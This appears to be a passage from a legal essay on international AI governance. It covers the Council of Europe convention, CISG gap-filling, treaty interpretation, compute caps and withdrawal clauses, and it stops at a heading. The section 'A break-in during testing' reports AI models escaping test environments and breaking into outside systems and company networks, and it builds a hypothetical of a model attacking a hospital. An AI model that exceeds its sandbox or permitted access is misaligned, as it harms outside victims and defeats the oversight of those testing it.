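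The usual reply is that stricter rules would have driven away the United States and other governments that preferred voluntary measures for companies. The United States did sign, although it had no federal AI law to apply to companies. Its State Department, which Rotenberg quotes, praised the convention as a baseline for "rights-respecting AI activities by governments". The phrase "by governments" suggests that American officials valued it mainly as a treaty about the public sector. Rotenberg expected the American decision on ratification to influence other non-European states, as it had with the Council of Europe's cybercrime convention, which has 76 parties.

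The record so far only partly supports the reply. Of the eleven outside states that helped negotiate the text, five have signed (Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay), but none has ratified, so none is yet bound by the convention's duties. The flexibility may still have kept them in the talks. The only signatory to ratify chose the stricter option, which was easy because it already had a matching statute. Nobody can know whether the others would have signed a stricter text, but I think the United States probably would not have.

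Letting states choose between two options seems defensible to me, but the second option should have come with minimum conditions. The drafters could have required any state that chose it to name a responsible regulator, publish the measures it relied on and renew its declaration every few years. A government with no AI statute could have met those conditions, and the other parties could have checked whether it had.

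### What it requires on frontier models

When the convention opened for signature, Engadget's *The US, UK, EU and other major nations have signed a landmark* called it an "AI safety treaty". The name is misleading if safety means preventing cyberattacks, biological weapons or a loss of human control. The convention's stated aim is to keep AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and its drafters say they did not intend to regulate AI technologies as such. The law firm Homburger's *Swiss AI Regulation* also notes that the convention contains no specific prohibitions.

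Human rights law does cover some of these dangers. The right to life is at stake if an attack using an AI model shuts down the hospital in country D and patients die, or if someone starts a pandemic with a model's help. A party could therefore read its duty to manage risks to human rights as a duty to test for dangerous capabilities, but the convention leaves this reading to each party. The table compares common proposals for frontier safety with the convention's nearest provisions.

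| Proposal | Nearest provision | What a party must do |
|---|---|---|
| Test models before release | Article 16 | Require testing before first use "where appropriate" |
| Protect models from theft | Article 12 | Promote reliability "as appropriate", which "could include" security requirements |
| Share reports of incidents | Article 25 | Exchange useful information "as appropriate", with no deadline |
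| Halt dangerous uses | Article 16 | Assess whether uses that it considers incompatible with human rights need a moratorium or ban |
| Independent audit | None; the explanatory report mentions auditors as a possible part of testing | Nothing specific |
| Limit the size of training runs | None | Nothing |

The duty to exchange information is the most useful of these for frontier models because it applies despite the research exemption. It covers risks that arise in research and in the private sector, so a government that learned of a dangerous capability in an unreleased model would have some duty to tell the other parties. But the duty applies only "as appropriate", which gives the government wide discretion to withhold the information.

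Suppose that A, a party to the convention, has chosen "other appropriate measures" and lets a developer release a model without testing it for cyberattack capabilities. Other parties could argue that A had failed to address the risk, and A could point to a voluntary code that the developer had signed. If A had instead applied the full convention to companies, the other parties could also cite Article 16, but A could answer that it had not considered testing appropriate for that model. In both cases, the other parties would have no clear rule in the text to hold A to.

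The EU's duties on makers of the most capable general-purpose models come from the AI Act, and the convention would not oblige other parties to copy them. European legislators seem to see this gap. In November 2026, eight months after consenting to the convention, the European Parliament voted by 405 to 133, with 60 abstentions, for a resolution that also calls for an international agreement on technologies with global security implications. The Brussels Times' *MEPs push for stricter AI oversight in European democracy and governance* reports that MEPs want the agreement modelled on nuclear non-proliferation.

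China, which has several leading developers, took no part in the negotiations, so it can join only if the Council of Europe invites it. The Council can do so only after the convention has entered into force and every existing party has agreed.

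## Gap-filling: what happens when the text is silent

The Council of Europe's convention leaves open whether a model is "available for use" if only its developer's staff use it. Every agreement has gaps like this, because its drafters did not foresee a question or could not agree on the answer. Gap-filling means settling a question that an agreement governs but does not answer, by using its general principles, outside standards or national law. A judge filling a gap in a contract can always fall back on some country's law, but a tribunal interpreting a treaty cannot, and may have to conclude that the states have no obligations to each other on the point.

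### Three steps in the sales convention

Article 7(2) of the UN sales convention, the CISG, sets out an order for filling gaps, and Schroeter lists it among the features that later commercial treaties took over. A court goes through three steps:

1. It asks whether the convention governs the matter at all. If not, national law applies. The claim of the visitor injured by the cracked press falls outside the convention, and so does a dispute about whether a contract is valid.
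2. If the convention governs the matter without settling it, the court looks for an answer in "the general principles on which it is based".
3. If it finds no such principle, the court applies the national law that its rules of private international law select.

The second step is to generalise from particular articles. Article 57, for example, normally requires a buyer to pay the price at the seller's place of business. A German appeal court inferred that other debts under the convention are also payable at the creditor's place of business, so a seller had to pay damages at the buyer's.

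The CISG contains no list of its general principles, so two courts can infer different ones. They can also disagree earlier, about whether the convention governs the question at all, and a judge who thinks it does not will not look for a principle. Schwenzer, in *Interpretation and Gap-Filling Under the CISG*, remarks that hardly any topic has received so much discussion.

### The missing interest rate

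Suppose the factory in Ohio keeps the press but pays for it two years late. Article 78 entitles the seller in Stuttgart to interest but sets no rate. One of the 1964 sales treaties had set it at the official discount rate in the seller's country plus 1%, and in 1976 UNCITRAL's working group wanted to keep that formula. But some countries opposed interest altogether, and others disliked the formula. At the 1980 conference, delegates debated three alternatives and agreed on none. According to Honnold's *Uniform Law for International Sales* (1987), they also rejected a proposal to leave the question to national law.

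This history supports both sides of the argument about the first step. Some courts conclude that the convention does not govern the rate and go directly to national law. Others reply that the drafters could have listed interest among the excluded subjects but did not, so judges must look for a general principle. The CISG Advisory Council's *Interest Under Article 78 CISG* (2013) takes the second view but concedes that the first has more support. The Council also sorted 274 decisions by the rate that the court or arbitrator applied.

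| Basis for the interest rate | Decisions |
|---|---|
| Law of the creditor's country | 103 |
| No rule stated | 48 |
| Law of the debtor's country | 27 |
| Whatever the claimant asked for | 22 |
| Law that the parties had chosen | 17 |
| Usual rate for the currency of the debt | 13 |
| Rate in the contract | 9 |
| Creditor's own borrowing costs, as damages | 9 |
| London interbank rate | 3 |
| A special treaty between two countries | 1 |
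| UNIDROIT or European contract principles | 1 |
| No interest awarded, question left open or a refund case | 21 |

The courts in the largest group all applied the creditor's law, but some reached it through private international law and others derived it from the convention's own principles.

The choice of interest rate can be worth a lot of money. In a Stockholm arbitration in 2007, a Brazilian seller asked for New York's rate of 9% and a Chinese buyer proposed the 7.56% that Chinese courts used. The arbitrator decided "in a broad-brush manner" on 6%, compounded twice a year. On a $1 million debt two years overdue, simple interest would be $180,000 at the seller's rate and $151,200 at the buyer's, while the arbitrator's formula gives about $125,500. Another gap is whether interest can compound. Among the cases UNCITRAL collected, one court applied its national law, another held that the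 convention rules out compounding, and a third required the creditor to prove it was entitled to compound interest.

The Advisory Council reasons that interest under Article 78, like the damages covered in the neighboring articles, is meant to compensate the creditor for its loss, so the rate should come from the place where the creditor does business and would have used the money. It proposes the rate that a court there would grant in a similar sale outside the convention. For the seller in Stuttgart, that is the German statutory rate for late payment between businesses, nine percentage points above a base rate. The rate still comes from national law, but every court would take it from the same country's law, so neither side could get a better rate by suing elsewhere.

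Courts don't have to follow the council's opinions, but some do. In February 2025, 45 years after the conference left the rate open, a new commercial court in Shanghai relied on the opinion to award a German seller interest under German law. According to China Justice Observer's *Chinese Court First Applies CISG Advisory Opinion on Overdue Payment Interest Rate* (2025), this was the first time a Chinese court had applied one of the council's opinions.

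### Rules that the parties never chose

Arbitrators often turn to the UNIDROIT Principles of International Commercial Contracts, first published in 1994 by an intergovernmental institute with 65 member states that works on unifying private law. The institute's working groups of contract lawyers compared national laws and restated the rules that most of them shared. Where the laws differed, the groups chose or designed the rule that seemed best for international trade. The Principles are not a treaty. Because they apply to all kinds of commercial contracts, they would suit a contract for access to an AI model better than the CISG would.

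Even if companies have not chosen the Principles in their contract, an arbitrator may use them to supply a missing term. Article 4.8 applies when the parties failed to agree on something important to their rights, and the arbitrator considers their intentions, the purpose of the contract, good faith and reasonableness. Suppose a developer promises to tell a cloud provider about security incidents but the contract sets no deadline. An arbitrator could supply one, perhaps a few days, because a warning that arrives after a month is no use to the provider.

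The Principles also fill the gap on interest. Article 7.4.9 sets the rate at the average that banks charge their best customers for short-term loans in the currency of payment, at the place of payment. UNILEX, a case database, lists 18 cases on the rate in its *Selected Cases by Article & Issues*. In a 1995 arbitration between an Austrian seller and a Swiss buyer, the arbitrator treated this article as one of the CISG's own general principles and awarded the buyer the London interbank rate plus 2%.

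The obvious objection is that this holds companies to rules they never accepted. It is also odd to find the general principles of a 1980 convention in a text from 1994, especially on a point that the 1980 delegates had tried and failed to settle. In 2005 a Chinese tribunal wrongly reasoned that the Principles applied because China and France were both "Member States" of them, when states can join only the institute.

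Courts can be stricter than arbitrators. Albandar (2025), in *Beyond the CISG*, describes *Singh v. Carnival*, a 2013 Florida case in which a party wanted to use the UNIDROIT Principles to interpret a defence under the main treaty on arbitration. The judge refused, partly because the treaty's members had not generally accepted their version of the defence. Albandar expects other courts to reason the same way about the CISG.

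In favour of the Principles, Albandar cites the legal scholar Alejandro Garro, who points out that they share the CISG's policy of preserving contracts where possible. The alternative may also be no more consensual, since the third step subjects parties who chose no law to a national law that one or both of them never picked. But a lawyer can usually work out in advance which national law that will be, whereas nobody can be sure that an arbitrator will apply the Principles. John Gotanda, another scholar Albandar discusses, takes a middle position that seems right. He argues that the Principles should not be the primary authority but can help a tribunal that has already looked for an answer in the CISG.

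### Reading a silent treaty

The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties has no counterpart to Article 7(2). Its Articles 31 and 32 deal with interpretation, and tribunals close most gaps in treaties by examining what the existing words can cover. Article 31 begins with the ordinary meaning of the words, in their context and in the light of the treaty's object and purpose. The interpreter must also take into account:

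- later agreements between the parties about the treaty's meaning;
- later practice, if it shows that the parties agree on that meaning;
- other rules of international law that apply between them.

Under Article 32, the drafting records can confirm the interpretation, or determine the meaning if the text remains ambiguous or leads to an absurd outcome.

The parties' later practice can support an interpretation far from a treaty's wording. Under the UN Charter, most Security Council decisions need the "concurring votes" of the five permanent members, which seems to require all five to vote yes. For decades, however, members did not treat an abstention as blocking a decision. When South Africa challenged a 1970 resolution because two permanent members had abstained, the International Court of Justice relied on that practice and upheld the resolution. But a majority cannot create such practice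 on its own. In 2014 the court refused to interpret the whaling convention in line with resolutions that Japan, a party to the convention, had not supported.

Courts can also apply old treaty terms to new activities. In 2009 the court held that an 1858 treaty giving Costa Rica a right to navigate a river "for the purposes of commerce" covered boats carrying tourists. Because the parties had used a general term in a treaty of unlimited duration, the judges presumed that the parties expected the term's meaning to change. "Deployment" might be such a term in an AI treaty.

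If none of this produces an answer, the rule from the *Lotus* case of 1927 favours the state that wants to act, because a court will not presume restrictions on a state's independence. A treaty tribunal can find that there is no duty, whereas a contract judge has to find some interest rate, even if it is zero.

### The duty to prevent harm across borders

The third item in Article 31's list covers customary law, and the most useful customary rule for AI is the duty of due diligence. A state must take reasonable care to stop activities on its territory from seriously harming other states. In 1946, mines in Albanian waters damaged two British warships and killed more than 40 sailors. The International Court of Justice held Albania responsible in 1949, without finding that it had laid the mines, because it must have known about them and gave no warning.

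A state that took proper care does not breach the duty to prevent cross-border harm merely because damage occurred. The duty also includes assessing risks in advance. In a 2010 case about pulp mills on the river between Argentina and Uruguay, the International Court of Justice held that a state must assess a project beforehand if it risks significant harm across a border. The court left each state to decide what the assessment contains. Applied to AI, this would require states to test dangerous models but let each state choose its own tests.

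The transfer is contested. Just Security's *Governing AI Agents Globally* concludes that states "arguably" have to exercise care over AI agents that companies develop or deploy on their territory, including towards private victims abroad. It also identifies two obstacles. An agent's acts are not directly attributable to a state, and states are usually responsible only for foreseeable harm, but agents can behave unpredictably.

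Governments are divided too. In 2015 a UN expert group agreed that states should not knowingly allow their territory to be used for wrongful cyber operations, but made this one of 11 voluntary norms. The Indian Express' *AI global governance needs China to sign on* counts these norms among the achievements of cyber diplomacy. France, Germany and Japan regard due diligence as a legal duty in cyberspace. The British government argued in 2021 that states would not have called the norm voluntary if the law already required it. That argument is fair for computer networks in general, but weaker where a government has specific warning that a laboratory's tests are reaching foreign hospitals, since that comes close to Albania's position.

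Even where the duty of due diligence applies, it does little for victims of an accident that nobody could reasonably have prevented. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) draws on nuclear liability and vaccine compensation schemes for ways to fill this gap, such as liability without proof of fault and pooled funds. States would have to agree on these measures, because no tribunal could derive them from due diligence.

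### How a fish standard gained legal weight

Technical standards can also fill gaps in the text. They are normally voluntary, but a treaty can give them legal force by referring to them, even without naming a particular standard.

The World Trade Organization's agreement on technical barriers to trade requires members to use relevant international standards as a basis for their product regulations, unless a standard would be ineffective or inappropriate for a legitimate aim. Peru used this rule against the European Community. A 1989 European regulation reserved the name "preserved sardines" for *Sardina pilchardus*, found mainly in European waters, but Peru exported a related Pacific species, *Sardinops sagax*. A voluntary standard from the Codex Alimentarius Commission, a UN food standards body, allowed the Pacific fish to be called sardines with a qualifying word, as in "Pacific sardines".

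The Europeans argued that the standard did not count because Codex had not adopted it by consensus, and that their consumers expected "sardines" to mean only the European fish. The WTO's Appellate Body rejected both arguments in 2002. It held that Peru had to prove that the standard was effective and appropriate, but found that Peru had done so. The Europeans changed their regulation the next year. They lost because they had promised to use international standards in general, even though they had never promised to follow the Codex standard on sardines.

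An international AI safety standard with demanding tests would put pressure on governments that have none of their own. Other countries could use a weak one to challenge a country that demands more, although after the sardines ruling the complaining country would have to prove that the weak standard was enough to achieve the stricter country's aim. The agreement covers goods, so it would apply to a robot with a model inside but generally not to a model that customers reach over the internet.

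The current standards barely address dangerous capabilities. The best known, ISO/IEC 42001, is an international standard for management systems published in December 2023. It requires a company to have policies, assigned responsibilities, risk assessments and internal audits. If a developer does all this properly, an auditor can certify it without checking whether its model can hack into a hospital's computers.

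The European Union gives standards a stronger role. Under the AI Act, a company that follows an EU-recognised standard is presumed to comply with the requirements that standard covers. The European Commission asked European standards bodies to write the main standards by April 2025, but they missed the deadline, and the first draft didn't go out for public comment until that October. Those standards are for high-risk uses such as hiring software. For the most capable general-purpose models, the Act lets developers rely on a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, until a recognised standard exists. The code covers cyberattacks and loss of control, so for now it fills the gap left by the formal standards.

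### A break-in during testing

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published by Anthropic in September 2026, reported that the company's Claude models had broken into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. According to the law firm Buchalter (2026), an OpenAI agent also escaped its test environment and entered company networks in July.

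Suppose an AI treaty is in force between countries A and D. Each party must ensure that developers test frontier models for dangerous capabilities "before deployment". The drafters did not define deployment or specify how to run the tests. A developer in A tests a new model that it has not released to anyone. The model gets out through a misconfigured network and breaks into a hospital in D. D accuses A of breaching the treaty.

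A wins on the ordinary meaning of the words. To deploy a model normally means to put it into use, and the developer was doing what the treaty requires, when the treaty requires it. D would appeal to the treaty's purpose of keeping dangerous models away from the public until somebody has checked them, and would argue that a model with access to live systems is already deployed. A tribunal might accept this, but it would have to stretch the word and read in a preliminary stage of sealed testing that the drafters never mentioned.

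The parties' practice could decide the question. If they had all treated earlier escapes as matters for the treaty, for instance by reporting them to one another as failures to comply, D could argue that they agreed on the wider meaning. Reports from only D and states that share its view would not be enough, as the whaling case shows. The drafting records could weaken D's argument if the negotiators had voted down a rule on test environments.

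Under a duty of due diligence, A's responsibility would depend on whether it could have foreseen the break-in and whether it took reasonable steps to prevent it, regardless of what "deployment" means. In early 2026, A might have argued that the break-in was unforeseeable. After the reports of that summer, a government with a frontier developer on its territory and no rules on isolating tests would find that much harder to argue. The duty would bind A even if it had never joined the treaty, provided that D could persuade a tribunal that the customary rule extends to AI.

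If the drafters had copied Article 7(2) into the treaty, D would have a stronger case. The treaty plainly governs the testing of frontier models, so a tribunal could infer from the duty to test that developers must protect outsiders from the danger they are testing for. A would reply that a treaty on what to test does not regulate laboratory security, which is the same kind of disagreement as the interest-rate dispute.

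The hospital itself may have claims under national law. In the United States, a June 2026 executive order directed prosecutors to prioritize cases against people who use AI to enter computers illegally, and Mondaq's *AI Authentication Management* notes that the main computer crime statute also lets victims sue. But the statute's central offences require intent or knowledge, and a developer that believed its test was sealed can deny both. Negligence is a better basis for a claim. Many countries apply the law of the place where the damage occurred, so the hospital might rely on D's law, although it would still need to prove what went wrong inside a laboratory in A.

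| Method | Answer | Who would be responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary meaning | No breach, because the developer had not deployed the model | Nobody |
| Object and purpose | Possible breach, if contact with live systems counts as deployment | A, towards D |
| Later practice | Breach only if all the parties had accepted the wider meaning | A, towards D |
| Drafting records | No breach if negotiators rejected a rule on test environments | Nobody |
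| Due diligence | Breach if the harm was foreseeable and A did too little | A, towards D, with or without the treaty |
| General principles, as in the CISG | Probable duty to contain the test | A, towards D |
| UNIDROIT Principles | An implied duty of care in the developer's contracts | The developer, towards its contract partners only |
| Technical standards | Little help from ISO/IEC 42001, which sets no containment level | Depends on the law that refers to the standard |
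| National law | Possible negligence claim | The developer, towards the hospital |

A short clause requiring sealed tests before a model can reach any system outside its developer's control would have settled the matter. Protocols and annexes can add such details later, but new kinds of incidents will always occur before an annex covers them, so the treaty also needs a rule for gaps. That rule could be adapted from Article 7(2), but it would need to replace the last step, national law, because neither A's law nor D's can decide what the two states owe each other. The last step could instead be a binding decision by a tribunal that both states have accepted in advance.

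## Changing the rules and leaving the agreement

A tribunal can interpret a word such as "deployment" to cover a new kind of incident. But if a treaty caps the computation that a developer may use to train a model, and better methods later make the cap pointless, only the parties can change it. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, an amendment normally binds only the parties that accept it.

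An amendment that needs acceptance by a set share of a treaty's parties may never take effect. The 1960 convention on the safety of life at sea (SOLAS), overseen by the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, entered into force in 1965. Governments adopted amendments to it in 1966, 1967, 1968, 1969, 1971 and 1973. Each needed acceptance by two thirds of the parties, and none got it. According to IMO's *Conventions*, an amendment under such a rule normally needed more acceptances than the convention itself had needed to enter into force. In 1974 governments adopted a new convention that included all the changes.

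The two main ways for drafters to avoid this problem are to leave the details to later agreements and to count a government's silence as acceptance.

### Leaving the details to protocols

A framework convention sets general duties, creates institutions, and leaves the detail to later treaties, called protocols. Most state their objectives and set up a conference of the parties, where governments keep negotiating. Usually only parties to the convention can join its protocols. In the 1985 Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer (separate from the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties), states promised mainly to cooperate on research. The Montreal Protocol then limited ozone-depleting chemicals in 1987.

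Villalobos and Maas propose a framework convention on AI that any state could join. They worry that the United States and its allies will otherwise agree on model safety rules mild enough to protect their lead, while China gathers developing countries around a separate treaty on sharing AI's benefits. The founding of the World AI Cooperation Organization without any G7 country fits their concern about China. In a single convention, states could make general promises on both subjects and leave the detailed rules for each to a separate protocol, which they could wait to write until they know more about what models can do.

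The drawback is that the early promises are vague, and some governments treat the minimum as all they have to do. Villalobos and Maas also cite the legal scholar Nele Matz-Lück, who argues that states choose a framework because they are deadlocked, so the protocols will be hard to negotiate too. The table shows how long some protocols took.

| Framework convention | Later agreement | Time between their entries into force |
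|---|---|---|
| Ozone layer (1988) | Montreal Protocol (1989) | 4 months |
| Biological diversity (1993) | Cartagena Protocol on modified organisms (2003) | 10 years |
| Biological diversity (1993) | Nagoya Protocol on genetic resources (2014) | 21 years |
| Climate change (1994) | Kyoto Protocol (2005) | 11 years |
| Climate change (1994) | Paris Agreement (2016) | 22 years |

The longest gaps overstate the delay, because governments did not start work on the Nagoya Protocol or the Paris Agreement until years after the conventions. The ozone negotiators also had an easier job, since a few companies made most of the chemicals. Frontier AI has few producers too, but the money at stake looks closer to that in climate change.

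Villalobos and Maas therefore recommend a hybrid. The convention would contain detailed duties wherever states already agree and list the protocols that the parties must negotiate, perhaps with deadlines. To limit computation, for example, the convention could require governments to count and report large training runs from the first day, and give the parties 18 months to agree on a protocol that sets the limit.

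A duty to negotiate does not guarantee a result. The 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has obliged its parties since 1970 to negotiate in good faith on disarmament, but the nuclear powers still have their weapons. A provisional limit in the convention that applied until the protocol replaced it would put more pressure on the parties than a deadline would.

### Counting silence as consent

Under tacit acceptance, a technical amendment binds every party that does not object by a deadline. IMO built this procedure into the 1974 version of SOLAS, and it works as follows:

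1. A committee open to all the parties adopts the amendment by a two-thirds majority of those voting.
2. IMO sends it to every party.
3. The parties have two years to object. The committee can set a different period by a two-thirds vote, but the treaty text on i-law, a legal database, sets a minimum of one year.
4. The amendment fails if more than a third of the parties object, or if the objectors' merchant fleets make up at least half of the world's tonnage.
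5. Otherwise it enters into force for everyone except the states that objected.

Amendments now generally enter into force within 18 to 24 months, whereas those of 1966 to 1973 never entered into force. The fast procedure covers most of the technical annexes, but changes to the convention's main articles still need acceptance by two thirds of the parties.

The tonnage test gives extra weight to states with large fleets, because rules that those states reject would cover little shipping. The right to object protects a government that cannot comply, although its ships may still have to meet the new rule in other countries' ports.

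The IMO's recent climate negotiations have exposed a weakness in this system. In April 2025 its environment committee approved a "net-zero framework", which would set a standard for ships' fuel and charge ships that miss it. The Center on Global Energy Policy's *Practical Gaps in the International Maritime Organization's Net-Zero Framework* describes the next step as formal adoption by a two-thirds vote in October. Adoption would have started the objection period under MARPOL, the convention on pollution from ships, which also uses tacit acceptance. But at the October meeting, some states proposed explicit acceptance instead, under which the rules would take effect only after enough governments had formally accepted them.

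The shipowners' association BIMCO considers this dispute crucial to what happened next. BIMCO's *The what, why and what's next of the 2nd MEPC Extraordinary Meeting* (2025) notes that MARPOL amendments take at least 16 months to enter into force, and that the draft contained fixed dates starting right after that period. With explicit acceptance, some deadlines might have passed before the rules had legal force. The delegates never voted on the procedure, because Saudi Arabia moved to adjourn and the majority agreed to adjourn for a year.

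The United States kept up the pressure in February 2026, when one of its officials warned that the IMO's future was at risk if it took decisions without explicit acceptance, according to The Maritime Executive's *U.S. Will Stick With the IMO* (2026). The adjourned meeting never resumed. Gao's *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty* (2026) reports that the committee closed its session on 4 December without a vote and with only an outline for a new text. The new rules would enter into force in 2029, two years later than planned, and ships would have to comply from 2030. Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026) describes the outline as weaker than the 2025 text, although most governments, including the EU, China and Brazil, supported the original.

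Tacit acceptance speeds up only the steps after an amendment is adopted, and opponents who expect to lose under it will attack the procedure itself. A cap on training would affect powerful companies far more than a rule on lifeboats does, so its opponents would probably deny that changing it was a technical matter. MARPOL leaves room for this dispute because it lets the committee choose explicit acceptance for an annex. An AI treaty could avoid the dispute by putting the cap in an annex that the parties can change only by tacit acceptance.

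### How a limit on computation ages

The usual measure of a training run is the number of arithmetic operations it takes, often called compute. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and lets the European Commission change the figure. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, points out that even a compute cap below what developers commonly use does not stop progress, because they also improve their data and algorithms.

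Suppose a treaty caps each training run at 10²⁵ operations, and better methods cut the compute needed to train an equally capable model by two-thirds every year. That rate is an assumption, since much of the relevant knowledge is secret. After *t* years, a run at the cap produces a model that would have taken 10²⁵ × 3*ᵗ* operations with the original methods. The cap is nine times looser after two years and 243 times looser after five, without any vote to relax it. If methods improved only twofold each year, the cap would still be 32 times looser after five years.

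The next table shows how far the cap would loosen while the parties waited for a lower one to take effect. The times for shipping exclude the negotiations before adoption.

| Procedure for lowering the cap | Delay | Loosening at 2× a year | Loosening at 3× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tacit acceptance, MARPOL minimum | 16 months | 2.5 times | 4.3 times |
| Tacit acceptance, slower cases at IMO | 24 months | 4 times | 9 times |
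| New protocol, at the pace of Kyoto | 11 years | 2,048 times | 177,147 times |

Even the fastest of these procedures would produce a cap that was out of date on arrival if the committee based it on current methods. The committee would have to forecast how efficient training will be when the new cap takes effect and set the number accordingly. To work for AI, a lowering procedure would also need several things that shipping rules do without:

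- **A measure of efficiency.** An international laboratory could train small reference models at regular intervals, and developers could report their own gains in confidence. Developers would have a reason to report small gains if large ones lowered the cap.
- **An automatic schedule.** The cap could fall every year by a factor written into the annex, and the parties could use tacit acceptance to correct the factor. A deadlock would then leave the cap falling, whereas a deadlock at IMO leaves the old rule in place.
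- **A different test for objections.** If the drafters replaced tonnage with a share of the world's AI computing power, the United States could probably block any change alone. A state that objected would also keep the old, looser cap, which would put pressure on its rivals to object too. The Montreal Protocol avoids this by letting a large majority tighten existing limits for every party.
- **A rule for older models.** The parties would have to decide whether a developer could keep using a model that it had trained lawfully under a higher cap.

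Lowering the cap eventually makes it harder to enforce. If each chip performs 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, 10,000 chips reach 10²⁵ operations in about 11.6 days. After five years of threefold annual gains, an equivalent cap would be 243 times lower, and 41 chips could reach it in the same time. Inspectors can find 10,000 chips in a building far more easily than 41 in an office. At some point the treaty would have to regulate what models can do, regardless of how much computation their training used. Finke thinks such limits are possible, but notes that nobody has yet defined levels of capability in a way that developers could not game.

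### Leaving lawfully

A government that no longer accepts a cap can also try to leave the treaty. Under Article 54 of the Vienna Convention, a state can withdraw as the treaty provides, or at any time if all the parties consent. Withdrawal clauses are "pervasive", according to Helfer's article *Exiting Treaties*.

Under Article 56 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a state may not withdraw from a treaty that has no withdrawal clause unless the parties intended to allow withdrawal or the nature of the treaty implies a right to it. If either exception applies, the state must give at least twelve months' notice. An AI treaty without a withdrawal clause would therefore be hard to leave lawfully, though a member could argue that one of the exceptions applied.

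Article 62 also lets a party leave a treaty if circumstances have fundamentally changed. The parties must not have foreseen the change, the original circumstances must have been an essential basis of their consent, and the change must radically transform the duties they still have to perform. Courts apply these conditions strictly. In 1992, Hungary relied on Article 62 to try to end a treaty with Czechoslovakia on building dams on the Danube, citing political change, poorer economic prospects and new environmental knowledge. The International Court of Justice rejected the argument in 1997, partly because advances in environmental knowledge were not completely unforeseen.

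Finke suggests that Article 62 might apply to an AI treaty if a state outside it gained a realistic chance of building more advanced AI than the members. This seems doubtful, because the drafters would almost certainly have foreseen that danger. If they want it to be grounds for leaving the treaty, they should say so in the text.

Leaving a treaty also has limits. *Exiting Custom* (Helfer, 2010) sets out the duties to act in good faith and give reasonable notice, and a presumption against leaving only part of a treaty. A state remains responsible for breaches it committed before its withdrawal took effect. It also remains bound by customary law, so leaving an AI treaty would not end any customary duty to prevent harm across borders.

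### North Korea and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

The best-known exit clause, Article X of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, allows a party to withdraw if it decides that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject have "jeopardized the supreme interests of its country". The party must give three months' notice to the other parties and the UN Security Council, and explain the events. The withdrawing state judges for itself whether the events are extraordinary, so in practice the notice and the explanation are the only constraints.

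North Korea joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985. In March 1993, after international inspectors demanded access to two suspicious sites, it gave notice of withdrawal, and in June it suspended the notice a day before it took effect. On 10 January 2003 it announced that it would leave the next day, since by its own count only one day of the old notice remained. It cited hostile American policy and a resolution of the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check compliance with the treaty.

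Other parties objected that a state cannot rely on notice it gave ten years earlier. Some also argued that a state in breach should not be able to escape responsibility by leaving. A new notice period would have ended in April 2003, but the dispute still matters because, if North Korea never validly left the treaty, every nuclear weapon it has made since is a breach. After North Korea's first nuclear test in 2006, the Security Council demanded that it retract its withdrawal. The parties have never formally settled North Korea's status.

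North Korea built up nuclear facilities and expertise while it was a member of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. A state could do the same under an AI treaty by joining, receiving advanced chips and test methods as a reward, and then giving notice that it will leave. The drafters could require a departing state to return the chips or keep them under inspection, and could pause the notice period while an accusation of breach is unresolved. Neither measure would stop a state that refuses to comply, but both would make its breach clear.

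### Finke's survey and proposal

Finke compared the endings of agreements on nuclear weapons, biological weapons, warships and the environment. The table gives each agreement's terms and its record up to mid-2026.

| Agreement | Duration | Notice for withdrawal | Who gave notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | To the end of 1936 at least | Two years | Japan, which ended the treaty for everyone |
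| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | 25 years, made indefinite in 1995 | Three months | North Korea, disputed |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, 1972 | Unlimited | Six months | United States, in 2001 |
| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Unlimited | Three months | Nobody |
| START, 1991 | 15 years | Six months | Nobody |
| New START, 2010 | Ten years, extended by five | Three months | Nobody, but Russia suspended its participation in 2023 |
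| Ozone convention and Montreal Protocol | Unlimited | One year, after the first four years | Nobody |
| Paris Agreement, 2015 | Unlimited | One year, after the first three years | United States, twice |
| Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, 2017 | Unlimited | Twelve months | Nobody |

None of them specifies when its limits should end because it has achieved its purpose. An AI treaty would need to, because most proposals to limit AI development expect governments to lift the limits eventually. Finke assumes that the NATO countries and China agree to cap training compute, that some weaker states stay out, and that a violator would mainly risk its reputation. A good condition for raising the cap would then meet four criteria, in this order of importance:

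1. *Accuracy*: it tracks whether AI has really become safer, even if companies try to manipulate it.
2. *Sovereignty*: it leaves each state a plausible way out if its view of the risks changes.
3. *Verifiability*: everyone can tell whether the parties have met it.
4. *Precedent*: something similar has worked in an earlier treaty.

No condition for lifting the cap does well on all four criteria. A fixed expiry date is easy to verify, but developers could spend the final year preparing to rush ahead once the cap ended. A period without serious AI incidents is weak evidence that more powerful models would be safe, and somebody who wanted to keep the cap could stage an incident. Finke also considers waiting for a single, internationally monitored AI project, but any state whose participation was essential could keep the cap in place by refusing to join.

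Progress in safety research and in society's resilience is the only condition that Finke rates high on accuracy, but it is hard to test. Finke discusses using a panel of experts, a list of research problems that scientists must solve, and a requirement that a model withstand attempts to make it produce harmful output. In one test of the last kind, paid testers spent about 3,000 hours on a system without finding a way to make it fail on all ten test questions. After its developers opened it to the public, several people found a way within five days.

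Finke would postpone the choice. The cap would apply for five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions for raising it. These would have to cover catastrophic misuse, severe social disruption and AI systems that escape control. If the parties could not agree on the conditions after five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. The ozone convention inspired this design, but Finke's limits would apply from the start.

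Finke's plan would work better with an automatic lowering schedule. At the assumed rate of threefold a year, a fixed cap would be 243 times looser after five years, so the parties would be deciding whether to relax a limit that had already lost most of its effect. The final vote also gives too much power to any government that wants the cap to end, since refusing both the conditions and the extension is enough to end it. The members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty decided its future by majority in 1995. An AI treaty could do the same, or continue unless a majority voted to end it.

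### Four months' notice

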